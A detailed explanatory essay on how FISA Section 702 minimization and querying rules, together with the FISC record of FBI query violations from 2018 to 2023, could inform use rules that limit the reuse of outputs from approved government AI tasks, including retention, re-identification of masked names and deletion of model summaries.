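# How Surveillance Minimization and Querying Rules Could Limit the Reuse of Authorized AI Outputs

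## Court approval of collection and the separate rules on use

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows US intelligence agencies to collect the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad, with compulsory help from US companies and without a warrant for each target. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), approves the program for up to a year at a time, mostly in secret. The court also approves rules on how long agencies may keep the messages, who may search them and for what reason, and when a report may name an American. An agency that lawfully holds a message can therefore still break the rules in how it searches for it.

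Government offices that use artificial intelligence on sensitive data can face a related problem. An approved task produces lists, scores and summaries that other people may want for other purposes. Section 702 is a useful precedent because its rules on later use are detailed and the court has published, with redactions, much of the record of how they failed.

### From individual orders to program-wide approval

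Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had long spied without warrants on people inside the country because of their political views. The act created the FISC, which today consists of eleven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice designates. Under Title I, the act's original scheme, the government applies to the court separately for each target. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the account or phone line the government wants to monitor.

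Section 702 came thirty years later. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces it to the surveillance that the Bush administration began outside FISA after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When that program came to light in 2005, the administration sought the court's approval. In January 2007 the court let the government decide whether there was probable cause that one party to a message was linked to Al Qaeda or an affiliated group. Four months later the court took back the power to make that decision, so the government had to file a separate application for every target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with a temporary law in August 2007 and with Section 702 in July 2008.

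Under Title I, a judge rules on surveillance of a particular person. Section 702, which the new law added, instead has the court rule on a program as a whole, including the subjects on which the agencies may gather intelligence and the procedures they must follow. The agencies choose each target.

### Targets and the people they write to

A target must be a non-U.S. person whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The agency must also expect that person to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence on an approved subject. "U.S. person" mainly means a citizen or lawful permanent resident, but also includes certain U.S. companies and associations. The agency does not have to show that the target has done anything wrong or works for a foreign government.

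An analyst proposes a selector (an identifier such as an email address or phone number) and writes down the facts behind the proposal. All proposals go through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in intercepting communications. Three trained NSA analysts review each one, according to the government's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, and the Justice Department checks every decision. A US provider must then hand over the target's messages.

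The statute bars an agency from targeting an American anywhere in the world, or targeting a foreigner abroad to reach a particular, known person in the United States. The agency may not intentionally collect a message when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States, and it may not collect messages that merely mention a target.

None of this keeps Americans' messages out of the government's holdings. When a foreign target writes to a cousin in Ohio, the government can collect the cousin's replies too. The agencies call this "incidental collection" because the cousin was not the target, but the amount collected may still be large. Nobody outside the government can say how large, and the booklet concedes that the agencies have been unable to devise an "accurate, repeatable, and meaningful estimate" of the rate.

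The number of targets gives a rough sense of the scale of collection. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 18 March, repeats an earlier finding that a new line of collection on drug trafficking was "virtually guaranteed" to pick up many messages containing no foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans.

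### Who receives the raw messages

Four agencies receive the program's data before anyone has reviewed it: the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). Only the NSA and the FBI collect the data, and the other two receive their share from them. The booklet describes the portion that goes to the FBI, the CIA and the NCTC as small and tied to each agency's mission. The court calls data in this state raw or "unminimized" information, meaning that no one has yet decided whether it contains foreign intelligence or whether the agency may keep it on some other ground.

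The FBI's position is especially delicate because it is both a police force and an intelligence agency, and a message with no intelligence value may still be strong evidence in a criminal case. Congress has therefore written restrictions into Section 702 that apply only to FBI searches.

Access also varies with the subject. Under the drug-trafficking program, the FBI may not search the raw messages for its own operations or investigations. The NSA and the CIA may search them, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that they may pass evidence of drug offenses, including offenses by Americans, to the FBI. An office can therefore receive, as part of a report, a message it may not search in raw form. The rules for the report determine whether this properly limits what the office receives or lets it get around the restriction.

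### What the court reviews each year

The yearly cycle begins with a certification, a sworn document in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence describe a category of foreign intelligence that they want to collect. The categories so far have been foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. With each certification come affidavits from the heads of the agencies and the following procedures:

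| Procedures | What they govern | Agencies that had them in the March 2025 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Whose messages an agency may collect | NSA, FBI |
| Minimization | Limits on acquiring, keeping and sharing information about U.S. persons | NSA, FBI, CIA, NCTC |
| Querying | Who may search raw information, for what reason and with what record | NSA, FBI, CIA, NCTC |

Querying procedures are the newest of these. Congress first required them in the FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017. The court reads them together with the minimization procedures because, in its view, the two "work hand in hand." A limit on sharing an American's messages protects that person less if anyone with access can search for the messages by name.

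The court must generally appoint outside advisers, or amici curiae ("friends of the court"), to offer a view other than the government's. It appointed two lawyers to this role for the 2025 renewal. The court must then approve the certification and procedures if the certification contains everything the statute requires and the procedures comply with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Otherwise, the government must either correct the defect within 30 days or else not begin the collection, or stop it if it has begun.

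The judges test the procedures both as written and as the agencies are likely to implement them. To assess likely implementation, they look at the agencies' conduct. The agencies must report every violation they identify, and the court studies those notices together with the results of oversight reviews and the trend over time. According to ODNI, the court has broad powers at this point and can end, change or limit the government's authority to use Section 702 if the record does not satisfy it. Through this examination of practice, the court found widespread improper FBI searches for Americans, which it described in opinions from 2018 to 2023.

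The court's approval of collection depends closely on the rules for use, as its February 2025 rejection of the first version of the drug-trafficking certification showed. The court objected to the treatment of a distinction in FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, not to the collection in general. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, while information about a U.S. person must be "necessary to" that ability. The court applied the looser standard to the choice of targets, who are all foreigners. But it held that the stricter standard governs once an agency searches with an American's name or shares information about an American, and that the NSA's and CIA's minimization and querying procedures had to state this explicitly.

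The court had accepted similar procedures for the older certifications, but it asked for more safeguards here because the drug program could reach targets with no tie to any foreign power and was likely to involve more Americans and collect more evidence of ordinary crime. The government amended the text, and the court approved it on 9 April 2025. So in the court's view, the reason that justified acquiring a message did not automatically justify searching for it or passing it on.

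### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. The 2024 renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, extended it to 20 April 2026, and a further amendment extended it to 12 June, when it lapsed. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats a week before the lapse to block an extension in a procedural vote. Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI.

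The lapse did not stop the collection. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a transition rule that keeps "any order, authorization, or directive" issued under the statute in force until it expires, with the FISC continuing its oversight until then. The court's latest order is dated 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to return to Title I and seek an order for each target.

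*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) still listed Section 702 as lapsed on 4 December 2026, with no reported action by Congress. Supporters hope to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) names the annual defense bill as the likely vehicle. Much of the argument is about how agencies may use the data they collect. One bill would extend Section 702 unchanged, while another would require a warrant before an agency searches the collected data for an American.

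The March 2026 opinion might be relevant to that argument, but the government has not released it. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and long-standing critic of the program, has read it and wrote in a letter to colleagues that it "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). Outsiders cannot yet check that description, so the recent record may be worse than the published one.

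### An approved AI task and the list it leaves behind

A hypothetical example shows how the same gap could arise with AI. An authorized government body approves the use of a model to analyze the messages of a foreign ransomware group, which locks victims' computer files and demands payment. The model's results include a list of 400 accounts in contact with the group, 30 of which belong to Americans. Some of the 30 probably belong to victims negotiating a ransom, some perhaps to consultants who negotiate for victims, and one or two might belong to accomplices, but the list does not show which are which. Later, another office that does different work asks for the list.

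So far everyone has kept to the approval. The job was an authorized AI task, meaning one that a competent body had approved for a stated purpose. The list is an AI output, as a summary, a score or a searchable index would be. The second office proposes reuse, which means using the output for a purpose, or sharing it with people, that the approval did not cover. The approval cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because when the body gave it, the list did not exist and nobody knew that there would be 30 Americans or who they would be. The FISC is in much the same position when it approves a certification without knowing which Americans will turn up in a target's mail, which is one reason it insists on rules for the later steps.

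The request could have a legitimate purpose. The government's booklet lists identifying cyberattack victims, so that the FBI can warn them, as a main reason for searching Section 702 data with Americans' names or addresses. An office that wanted to warn the 30 would have a good case, while one that wanted the same list to open files on them would have a much weaker one.

It is less clear whether the existing rules would cover the list at all. They apply to particular acts, such as keeping a message, searching for an American or sending out a report, but here a model assembled 30 Americans' accounts without anyone typing in an American's name. It is also uncertain whether the list counts as raw or unminimized information. The NCTC's procedures define raw information as data in substantially its original format, or data converted only as far as an analyst needs to assess it. A compiled list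 of contacts arguably goes beyond that. But under ODNI's definition, information remains unminimized until someone has judged whether it contains foreign intelligence or whether the agency may otherwise keep it, and no person has made that judgment about the 30 Americans' accounts.

A use rule is a binding condition on what may be done with information after its collection or production has been approved. Such a rule could in principle cover the list from the moment the model produces it. The history of Section 702 offers a good deal of evidence about what the rule would have to contain, and whether officials under pressure would follow it any better than the FBI followed its querying rules before 2023.

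## Minimization: limits on keeping, identifying and sharing information

Despite their name, minimization procedures do not require an agency to hold as little as it can. The definition in the statute (50 U.S.C. 1801(h)) weighs the limits against the government's need for intelligence. In plain words, it requires:

1. specific procedures, reasonably designed for the purpose and technique of the particular surveillance, that minimize how much private information about Americans an agency acquires and keeps, and that prohibit sharing it, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows;
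2. a ban on sharing private information in a form that identifies an American, unless the information is intelligence about a listed threat such as terrorism, or the reader needs the name to understand foreign intelligence or judge its importance;
3. permission, despite the other two rules, to keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement purposes.

The definition does not protect foreigners, and agencies often have to guess who is foreign. Their rules presume that a person known to be in the United States is a U.S. person. They presume that anyone abroad or in an unknown place is not, unless something suggests otherwise. An American living in Berlin may therefore go unprotected until an analyst notices a sign that they are American.

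### One email, from collection to recall

Suppose the NSA has targeted the email account of a purchasing agent abroad who buys parts for a foreign missile program. A sales manager at an Ohio machine-tool company emails him a price for a lathe and mentions that she will be slow to reply because her husband is in the hospital. She and her employer are U.S. persons. The NSA now holds her email. The FBI may also hold a copy if the purchasing agent is relevant to a full national security investigation it has open.

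The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), which the 2025 renewal left largely intact, require the agency to destroy an American's information as soon as it can practicably tell that the information does not belong in its files, for instance because it contains no foreign intelligence. If nobody looks at an email, the agency may keep it for up to five years, or longer if it determines that that specific email meets the standard for keeping it. The five years run from the day the certification expires, so an email that arrives in the first week of a one-year certification can stay for almost six.

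The FBI's *Minimization Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) set different periods depending on what its staff have done with the message:

| State of the message in the FBI's main systems | How long the FBI may keep it, counted from the certification's expiry |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 5 years, unless a senior executive extends the period |
| Someone has reviewed it without finding intelligence or evidence | 10 years with full access, then 5 more in which a search shows only that a match exists |
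| Someone has judged it to be foreign intelligence, necessary to understand such intelligence, or evidence of a crime | No limit in these rules |
| It appears to be encrypted | As long as codebreakers can use it; the periods above then run from decryption if that comes later |

The FBI may keep the email for fifteen years if an agent opens it and finds nothing useful, but for only five if no one opens it. It is sensible to let a colleague look again later, since the price of a lathe may mean little until the FBI learns what the lathe is for.

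Suppose next that an NSA analyst reads the email, decides that it is foreign intelligence because it shows what the missile program is trying to buy, and writes a report for other agencies. The analyst would usually mask the American's identity, which means replacing it with a generic label, here perhaps "U.S. Person 1" at "U.S. Company 1". The label must be generic enough that a reader "cannot reasonably" connect the information with an identifiable American.

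The NSA may print a real name only if the recipient needs it for official duties and at least one further condition holds. For example, the American may have consented, or may be a terrorist, an agent of a foreign power or a target of foreign spies. The name may also be necessary to understand the intelligence. The company's name might well pass that last test, because a reader who knows the firm can judge what its lathes can do, but the sales manager's name probably would not. Her husband's illness would count as sensitive under the FBI's rules, as would religious, political and sexual matters, among others. FBI staff may put such details in a report only if they are themselves intelligence, evidence of a crime or necessary to understand the intelligence.

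A reader who still wants the manager's name must formally request it from the agency that wrote the report. That agency decides whether the reader has a legitimate need to know, and it records who asked and what it decided. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), an article on how language models would affect these rules, describes this procedure.

Finally, suppose that the Justice Department, which checks every targeting decision, doubts that the NSA had good grounds to target the purchasing agent. The NSA then has 10 business days to begin tracing everything it collected from the account and every report that used that material, and 90 days to finish. It puts the items on its Master Purge List, which limits their further use. Once the department and ODNI confirm the mistake, the NSA has 30 more days to destroy the items and to revise or recall the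 reports. A recall is a notice that recipients may no longer disclose or use a report for any purpose. If the NSA misses a deadline, the Justice Department must tell the court.

### How the exceptions carry information to new uses

The time limits, and often the masking of names, no longer apply once someone judges a message to be intelligence or evidence. That judgment depends much more on what the message contains than on why it was collected. If the sales manager had also written that her company hides income from the tax authorities, the FBI could keep that passage indefinitely and send it, with her name, to federal or state investigators, even though tax fraud is unrelated to missiles.

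For such a transfer, the rules require the FBI to state that nobody may use the information, "or any information derived therefrom", in a criminal proceeding without the Attorney General's advance approval. This restricts the information's use in court but leaves investigators free to follow the lead.

Foreign intelligence can be shared at least as widely. Possible recipients include federal, state, local and tribal officials with national security duties, foreign governments and, if the intelligence concerns a computer intrusion, private companies. If a copy of the ransomware list from the earlier example reached the FBI and its staff judged the 30 Americans' accounts to be foreign intelligence, the minimization rules would set no date for deleting the copy and would let the FBI share it with any of these officials whose work required it. They might include officials who wanted to warn the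 victims as well as officials who wanted to investigate them.

Some of the rules are much narrower. Federal prosecutors may see raw messages, including ones nobody has yet assessed, but their request must specify the system, the targeted accounts, the reason and the duration. FBI officials decide case by case, and access ends no later than the investigation or prosecution. Each approval covers a particular use by particular people for a limited time, and a rule for AI outputs would need roughly the same limits.

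Another narrow rule lets the FBI send evidence of child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes leads to the police. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court requires the government to report each year how many Section 702 items the center has received and how many times the center has passed such information on. The government must also explain any change in policy on releasing the material to an Interpol database before making the change. The court can therefore see some of what happens after the first transfer.

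The exceptions are hard to object to in principle, since few people would want an agency to destroy evidence of a kidnapping that it found while looking for missile parts. But an exception that seems reasonable for one kind of collection may let through far too much information when applied to another.

### Tighter rules for the drug-trafficking collection

The court raised this concern in February 2025, when it rejected the first version of the drug-trafficking rules. It called the government's interest in fighting international drug trafficking "compelling" but faulted the NSA's and CIA's rules for not spelling out the stricter "necessary to" test for information about Americans.

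The government had argued that the rules already contained this test because they referred to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, and that agency staff knew the standard well. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was not persuaded, and suggested adding practical guidance on how to apply the test. The court explained again in March that drug collection could reach minor figures in the trade and was likely to bring in a lot of material that did not meet the test. An analyst who applied the looser standard out of habit would make many more mistakes with this data than with the older collections.

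The court found a second defect in the rules on sharing evidence of crime. For some drug offenses, the NSA had proposed requiring a high-level official to find in writing that the evidence concerned significant quantities of drugs, or acts that made them more lethal, and that sharing it was necessary to protect against serious crime. The government said this safeguard would keep the program from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control". But it did not cover offenses involving international trafficking in the drugs the program was about. Evidence of those offenses could also fail the stricter test for intelligence about Americans, and the NSA could then have passed it to the police without the official's finding. The court suggested applying the safeguard to both kinds of offense.

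Because of these defects, the rules satisfied neither the statute nor the Fourth Amendment. ODNI (2025) describes the grounds as "narrow", but the ruling matters for any scheme that approves a task first and controls its results later. In March the court let similar wording stand for the older certifications. Their targets had to be connected with a foreign government, a terrorist group or weapons proliferation, so the targets' messages were less likely to include information about ordinary crime or marginal facts about Americans. Whether the wording was adequate thus depended on the collection, which fits the statute's requirement that procedures be designed for "the particular surveillance".

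Travel vetting is a smaller example. Congress required the agencies to let officials check foreigners seeking to enter the country against Section 702 data, and the NSA may run these checks without expecting to find intelligence. If a check turns up information about an American, the NSA may share it only after a senior official determines in writing that it fits one of a few categories. The 2025 renewal narrowed the main category to significant intelligence necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. As of January 2025, the NSA reported that it had shared no American's information under this provision.

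### Failures to delete and recall

Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, testified in January 2026 that agencies had "repeatedly, and in some cases systemically" broken limits on retention and sharing as well as on searches. The best-documented recent case of over-retention began with a software update.

A coding error in a November 2020 update to one of the FBI's systems stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats that had no attachments. As a result, the FBI kept 72,391,011 products (its term for items such as a single email) longer than the rules allow. Some came from six Section 702 certifications of 2015 and 2016, and others came from surveillance and searches under older parts of FISA. The court described the problem in September 2024.

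The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that FBI staff opened 130,514 products after the deletion date and that 193 disseminations of the information followed. Staff opened only about one product in 550, and the figures do not separate Section 702 messages from the rest or show how many of the products concerned Americans. But the FBI had to trace each of the 193 disseminations and, where necessary, withdraw it. By December 2024 it had deleted all but 380 of the products, which it was keeping because of litigation or because it had not finished recalling reports that used them.

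This could happen without any agent deciding to break the rule. The five-year limit depended on code that nobody had checked well enough, and an item that should have been deleted looked just like one the FBI could lawfully keep. An AI system whose outputs were supposed to expire would have the same problem, so a deletion rule needs a separate test that deletion has occurred.

Recalling a report is harder than deleting a message because other people hold the copies. In February 2025 ODNI told the court that the intelligence agencies knew when they had to send a recall notice and what a recipient had to do. But the agencies were still working out how to reach recipients other than the four that receive raw data. ODNI was also examining systems that are not mainly report libraries but may contain information from a recalled report, and considering whether there was any reasonable way to find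 and remove that information. The agencies had not finished confirming that their systems could track recalls in every scenario. The court required an update by 30 January 2026, including any cases of noncompliance.

An export-control officer might read the NSA's report on the sales manager's email, copy two sentences into a briefing and add the company to a spreadsheet of firms to watch. If the NSA recalled the report a year later, the officer would delete it, but the spreadsheet would have no reference to the report, and a colleague who had joined a month earlier would not know why the company was listed.

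### Language models and the five-year limit

Retention limits have worked partly because agencies collect more than their staff can read. Many messages go unread, and software eventually deletes them. Just Security argues that large language models remove that practical limit because they can read and write so much text. A model could go through the unread messages and draft a foreign intelligence justification for keeping each one. Analysts might also mark more material as potentially valuable, hoping that a model will later find connections they cannot see. The five-year limit would remain in force, but fewer messages would be deleted under it.

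This argument rests on the text of the rules, because the government has not disclosed how it uses such models on Section 702 data and any court ruling on the subject remains classified. The rules do set some limits. A senior NSA official may extend the retention period for a whole category of messages, but only in writing, for a specified time and with notice to the court. The limits on keeping single items are weaker. The NSA must determine that each item meets the retention standard, but the rule does not name the official who makes that determination or require anyone to spend a minimum time on it. When an analyst had to spend ten minutes writing each justification, the work involved limited the number of justifications.

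An official's signature could become a weak check if a model produced justifications in large numbers. Reviewing 100,000 of them at 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks, so the official would probably sample them or approve them in bulk.

The FBI has already had a small accident of this kind with much simpler software. To help staff manage their work, one of its systems had an alert that automatically marked messages as empty. The deletion software could treat any marked message as one that somebody had reviewed, and reviewed messages are kept longer. Some of the "empty" messages had content in their headers, and the alert wrongly marked others because service providers had changed their formats. The FBI switched the alert off in October 2024, but it cannot tell the software's marks from those made by people, so it does not know how much it kept too long.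 The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the effect on privacy was probably slight because the messages held little data. The stakes would be much higher if a language model marked full messages as valuable, so it would be more important to keep machine marks separate from human ones.

AI models could also shorten retention. An agency could instruct a model to find Americans' messages that have no intelligence value and send them to an analyst for early deletion. The NSA already has a duty to destroy such messages once it recognizes them, and faster reading should help it recognize them sooner. Whether models lengthen or shorten retention therefore depends a good deal on their instructions, and the current rules contain little about those.

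### Finding the person behind the label

Under masking, a reader who sees only "U.S. Person 1" is supposed to have to ask for the name. Just Security argues that a language model could work it out from a collection of reports, "with no specific request and no obvious paper trail". A masked report still needs enough detail to be useful. Suppose that one report on the missile program mentions an Ohio maker of precision lathes, another places its sales manager at a trade fair in Stuttgart in March, and a third notes that she speaks Turkish. Each detail fits many people, but a model that combined all three with the fair's public list of exhibitors and a few professional profiles might be able to identify her.

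A determined analyst could do the same, but a model might do it quickly for hundreds of labels, perhaps while answering some other question. The result may then affect which leads an office pursues, even though the agency that masked the name never had a chance to refuse.

How often this would succeed is uncertain. The article presents no test on masked intelligence reports. It relies on re-identification studies discussed in an earlier piece on data the government buys from commercial brokers, and success rates for commercial data are weak evidence for masked reports. People may be harder to identify in these reports, because the writers are trying to conceal them and the most revealing facts may appear nowhere else. In some cases they may be easier to identify, because readers in government have records that outside researchers lack.

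A wrong guess could do more harm than a correct one. Language models can produce false statements that sound confident, so a model might attribute the missile purchase to a different sales manager at a different company. She would have little chance of finding out that she had been wrongly identified. An official unmasking request is more reliable than a model's inference because the agency that answers it knows the name.

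The NSA's standard could in principle adapt to this. If the standard is that readers cannot reasonably connect a masked report with an identifiable person, then what counts as reasonable should depend on the tools readers have. A mask that was adequate in 2015 may not be adequate now. Before releasing a report, the agency could give a model the draft and the other material its readers can see, and ask it to name the person. This would catch some weak masks, but not those that fail because of information in later reports.

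### Whether a summary inherits the deletion date

Suppose a model reads the sales manager's email and writes, "An Ohio lathe maker is willing to sell to the program; the contact is under strain at home." Five years later, the software deletes the email. Whether the model's sentence must also be deleted depends on what kind of information it is, and the rules only partly settle this.

The minimization rules are clearest about sharing. The FBI's rules cover "copies, transcriptions, summaries, and other documents" that contain information from the surveillance, so the limits on dissemination apply to a summary even if it uses new words. The NSA's duty to recall improperly collected information also covers reports that contain it.

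The rules on deletion are less clear. The FBI's 5-, 10- and 15-year periods apply to data in its main electronic systems, and the five-year period covers raw information. The FBI defines raw information much as the NCTC does, and lists verbatim translations as an example. A short summary that helps an agent decide whether to open an email might also qualify, but one that combines forty emails and draws a conclusion probably would not. Information that the FBI keeps "in any other form" falls under the Attorney General's guidelines and the National Archives' procedures for investigative records. A summary in a case file could therefore follow a different retention schedule from the email it summarizes.

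This may do little harm when a person writes the summary, because that person has normally read the message and can judge whether it should be kept. A model can summarize everything before anyone has made that judgment, which leaves the agency with text that is no longer quite raw but that nobody has assessed.

It is even harder to tell whether the retention limits cover inferences. The model used a remark about a hospital to infer that the sales manager was under strain, which she never wrote. That inference should surely be deleted when its only basis is deleted, or a model could turn expiring messages into permanent opinions about the people who wrote them. But the wording does not settle the point. One could argue that the government never acquired the inference from the surveillance, since no message contained it. The FBI's rules expressly cover "any information derived" from the surveillance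 in the notice about criminal proceedings, but not in the retention periods. A lawyer for the government could say that the omission was deliberate, though it seems more likely that nobody was thinking about machine-made inferences.

Even if everyone accepts that outputs inherit the date, agencies may not know where the information has gone. The FBI monitors its employees' computer activity to catch insider threats, and it told the court that the resulting records probably include some raw surveillance data, although it had not identified any instances. An AI system would leave information in more places, such as saved prompts, drafts and search indexes. For the ransomware list, deletion would mean finding the 400 entries, any scores based on them and any summary that quotes them.

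### Human approval, source links and access limits

The most obvious safeguard is to require a person to approve what a model produces. The NSA already requires a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency disseminates it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has ordered the government to report promptly any change to that requirement and any information disseminated without human review. This reporting is useful because the court would learn if the agency automated the review.

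The value of review depends on what the analyst does. Just Security points to research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, and a tired reader may find little reason to object to a well-written justification. Review also comes late, when information is about to be disseminated. If an analyst in another agency uses a model to guess a masked name and keeps the guess to himself, there is no dissemination to approve. A stronger version would require the analyst to open the original message and record a reason in his own words. This would slow the work down, but slowness is part of what protected people before.

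In retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up documents in a chosen collection and cites them in its answer. Intelligence standards already require finished reports to identify their sources, and links to those sources would help readers check claims. The links might help even more with deletion, since an agency that purges an email could look up every output that cites it. Just Security calls the method unproven in this setting and notes that the government has not disclosed whether it uses it. A citation shows that the model retrieved a document, but not that the document supports the sentence or that nothing else influenced the sentence. The link is also lost when someone retypes the sentence into a briefing, as with the export-control officer's spreadsheet.

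Access limits rely less on anyone's judgment. The agencies must already restrict raw data to trained staff who need it, and the FBI must keep records of who has had access. But the risk of re-identification comes from masked reports, which many more people may read, and from the number of them that a model can compare at once. An agency could confine a model to the reports for a single investigation. This would make it harder to identify the sales manager, but also harder to notice that the same purchasing agent had approached four other companies. An agency that wants its model to find connections across thousands of reports cannot easily prevent it from finding connections that reveal who a masked person is.

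## The FBI query standard and its violations, 2018 to 2023

The minimization rules mostly apply after someone has opened a message. The querying rules apply earlier, when someone types a name or an email address into a system that holds raw information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) applied the statutory definition of a query, which is the use of one or more terms to retrieve stored, unminimized communications of or about Americans, or related data such as who wrote to whom. A search therefore counts as a query even if nobody opens the results.

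A U.S.-person query uses a term that is reasonably likely to identify a specific American. The FBI's querying rules (2021) list names, unique titles, official identification numbers and street addresses as possible examples, and leave trained staff to judge doubtful terms. The presumption that a person in the United States is a U.S. person also applies to queries.

### The three parts of the standard

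Every FBI search of raw information must meet the query standard. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, divides the current version into three requirements. The search must have the purpose of retrieving foreign intelligence, its terms must fit that purpose reasonably closely, and specific facts must indicate that it is reasonably likely to succeed. These hypothetical searches concern the Ohio sales manager who offered a lathe to a foreign missile program:

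| Requirement | A search that would comply | A search that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An agent on the missile case searches for her email address to learn what the program is trying to buy | The agent searches for the same address because he is thinking of buying her house |
| Breadth of terms | Her full email address, limited to the months of the negotiation | Her surname alone, which also returns messages about everyone who shares it |
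| Factual basis | Her address, after an informant reports that she has been writing to the purchasing agent | The address of a rival lathe maker, when the agent knows only that the rival sells similar machines |

Some FBI staff broke the purpose requirement by searching for personal reasons. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said in 2018 that these cases worried it less than others, since no rule could completely prevent them. On breadth, the court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) mentions 134 searches between November 2019 and August 2020 that were "improperly tailored".

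Most of the violations in the published rulings concern the factual basis. The Section 702 data consists of messages to and from foreign intelligence targets. An agent may have good reason to think that a man robbed a bank, but the robbery doesn't suggest that he wrote to one of those targets. In 2021, the Justice Department prepared guidance telling FBI staff that a search must be likely to find something in the collection they are searching.

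An FBI analyst searched the identifiers of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in a single batch job, explaining that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the identifiers had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities to meet the query standard. The analyst's reason for suspicion concerned the campaign, and for nearly all the donors it did not extend to them as individuals.

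At the time of the 2021 order, the FBI's written rules required only that a search be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The three requirements came instead from the government's explanations to the court, where it had described the standard as high. An agent who read only the rules could easily have missed how much the government had promised the court.

### Searches for evidence of ordinary crime

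The reference to evidence of a crime let the FBI search for more than the other agencies could. Staff at the NSA, the CIA and the NCTC could search raw Section 702 data only for foreign intelligence, but until 2024, FBI staff could also look for evidence of crimes with no foreign connection. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, current law forbids the FBI to search the data solely for evidence of ordinary crimes, unless the search could help stop a threat to life or the government needs it for court proceedings.

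In January 2018 Congress had taken a more limited step, restricting the reading of the results but not the search. The FBI now needed an order from the FISC before it opened the contents of a message if all of the following were true:

- it had found the message with an American's identifier;
- it had not designed the search to find foreign intelligence;
- it was acting in connection with a criminal investigation that it had formally opened on a factual basis and that did not relate to national security.

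The court could issue the order only if it found probable cause that the contents would provide evidence of a crime. The FBI did not need the order if it reasonably believed the contents might help avert a threat of death or serious injury.

This protection did not cover searches made before the FBI had opened such an investigation, when the agent probably knew least about the person. An agent who claimed to be looking for foreign intelligence did not need an order either, so the requirement depended on how agents described their own searches. By September 2021 the government had reported several violations of the requirement and had never applied for an order.

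### The 2018 ruling and the appeal

The government submitted the first separate querying procedures in March 2018. The court raised objections, received amended rules in September and still rejected part of them on 18 October, on two grounds (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019, *Summary*).

The court's first ground was that the FBI's proposed record-keeping did not satisfy the new law, which required a record of each U.S.-person term that an agency used in a search. The FBI had proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones used such terms.

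The second concerned what FBI staff had been doing. The court accepted the query standard as written, but found that the FBI's procedures, as staff carried them out, were inconsistent with the statute's minimization requirement and unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019) lists the main incidents behind this finding. In March 2017, against the advice of its general counsel's office, the FBI searched with more than 70,000 identifiers associated with people who had access to its buildings and computer systems. The Washington Post describes the identifiers as email addresses or phone numbers, so there were probably fewer people than identifiers. On a single day in December 2017, the FBI ran more than 6,800 searches using Americans' Social Security numbers. That month, an official also improperly reviewed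 raw information from 1,600 U.S.-person queries.

These were the cases that reviewers happened to find. The FBI ran 3.1 million searches on one of its systems in 2017 but did not mark which ones were for Americans, so nobody could count those searches. The Justice Department reviewed only a small portion of the total, and its reviewers did not visit some field offices for two years or more. The FBI also encouraged its staff to make "maximal use" of searches, even in the earliest stages of an investigation, provided they followed the rules. The court thought this policy made careless searches more likely.

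In its Fourth Amendment analysis, the court weighed the government's interest in foreign intelligence, which it called "particularly intense", against the intrusion on Americans' privacy and the quality of the safeguards. It found the safeguards too weak, given the demonstrated risk of error and abuse. As a remedy, it recommended that FBI staff write down why a U.S.-person query met the standard before they opened any contents the query returned.

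The government appealed, arguing that if agents had to work out who was American, they would have less time for investigations and public safety would suffer. In July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISC, ruled against the government, so the FBI had to record, where reasonably feasible, whether a term related to a U.S. person. According to the Brennan Center, the review court thought this requirement would merely add one "largely ministerial" item to a checklist that agents probably worked through already. The definition of a U.S.-person term did not require certainty, and the presumptions covered cases in which agents knew little.

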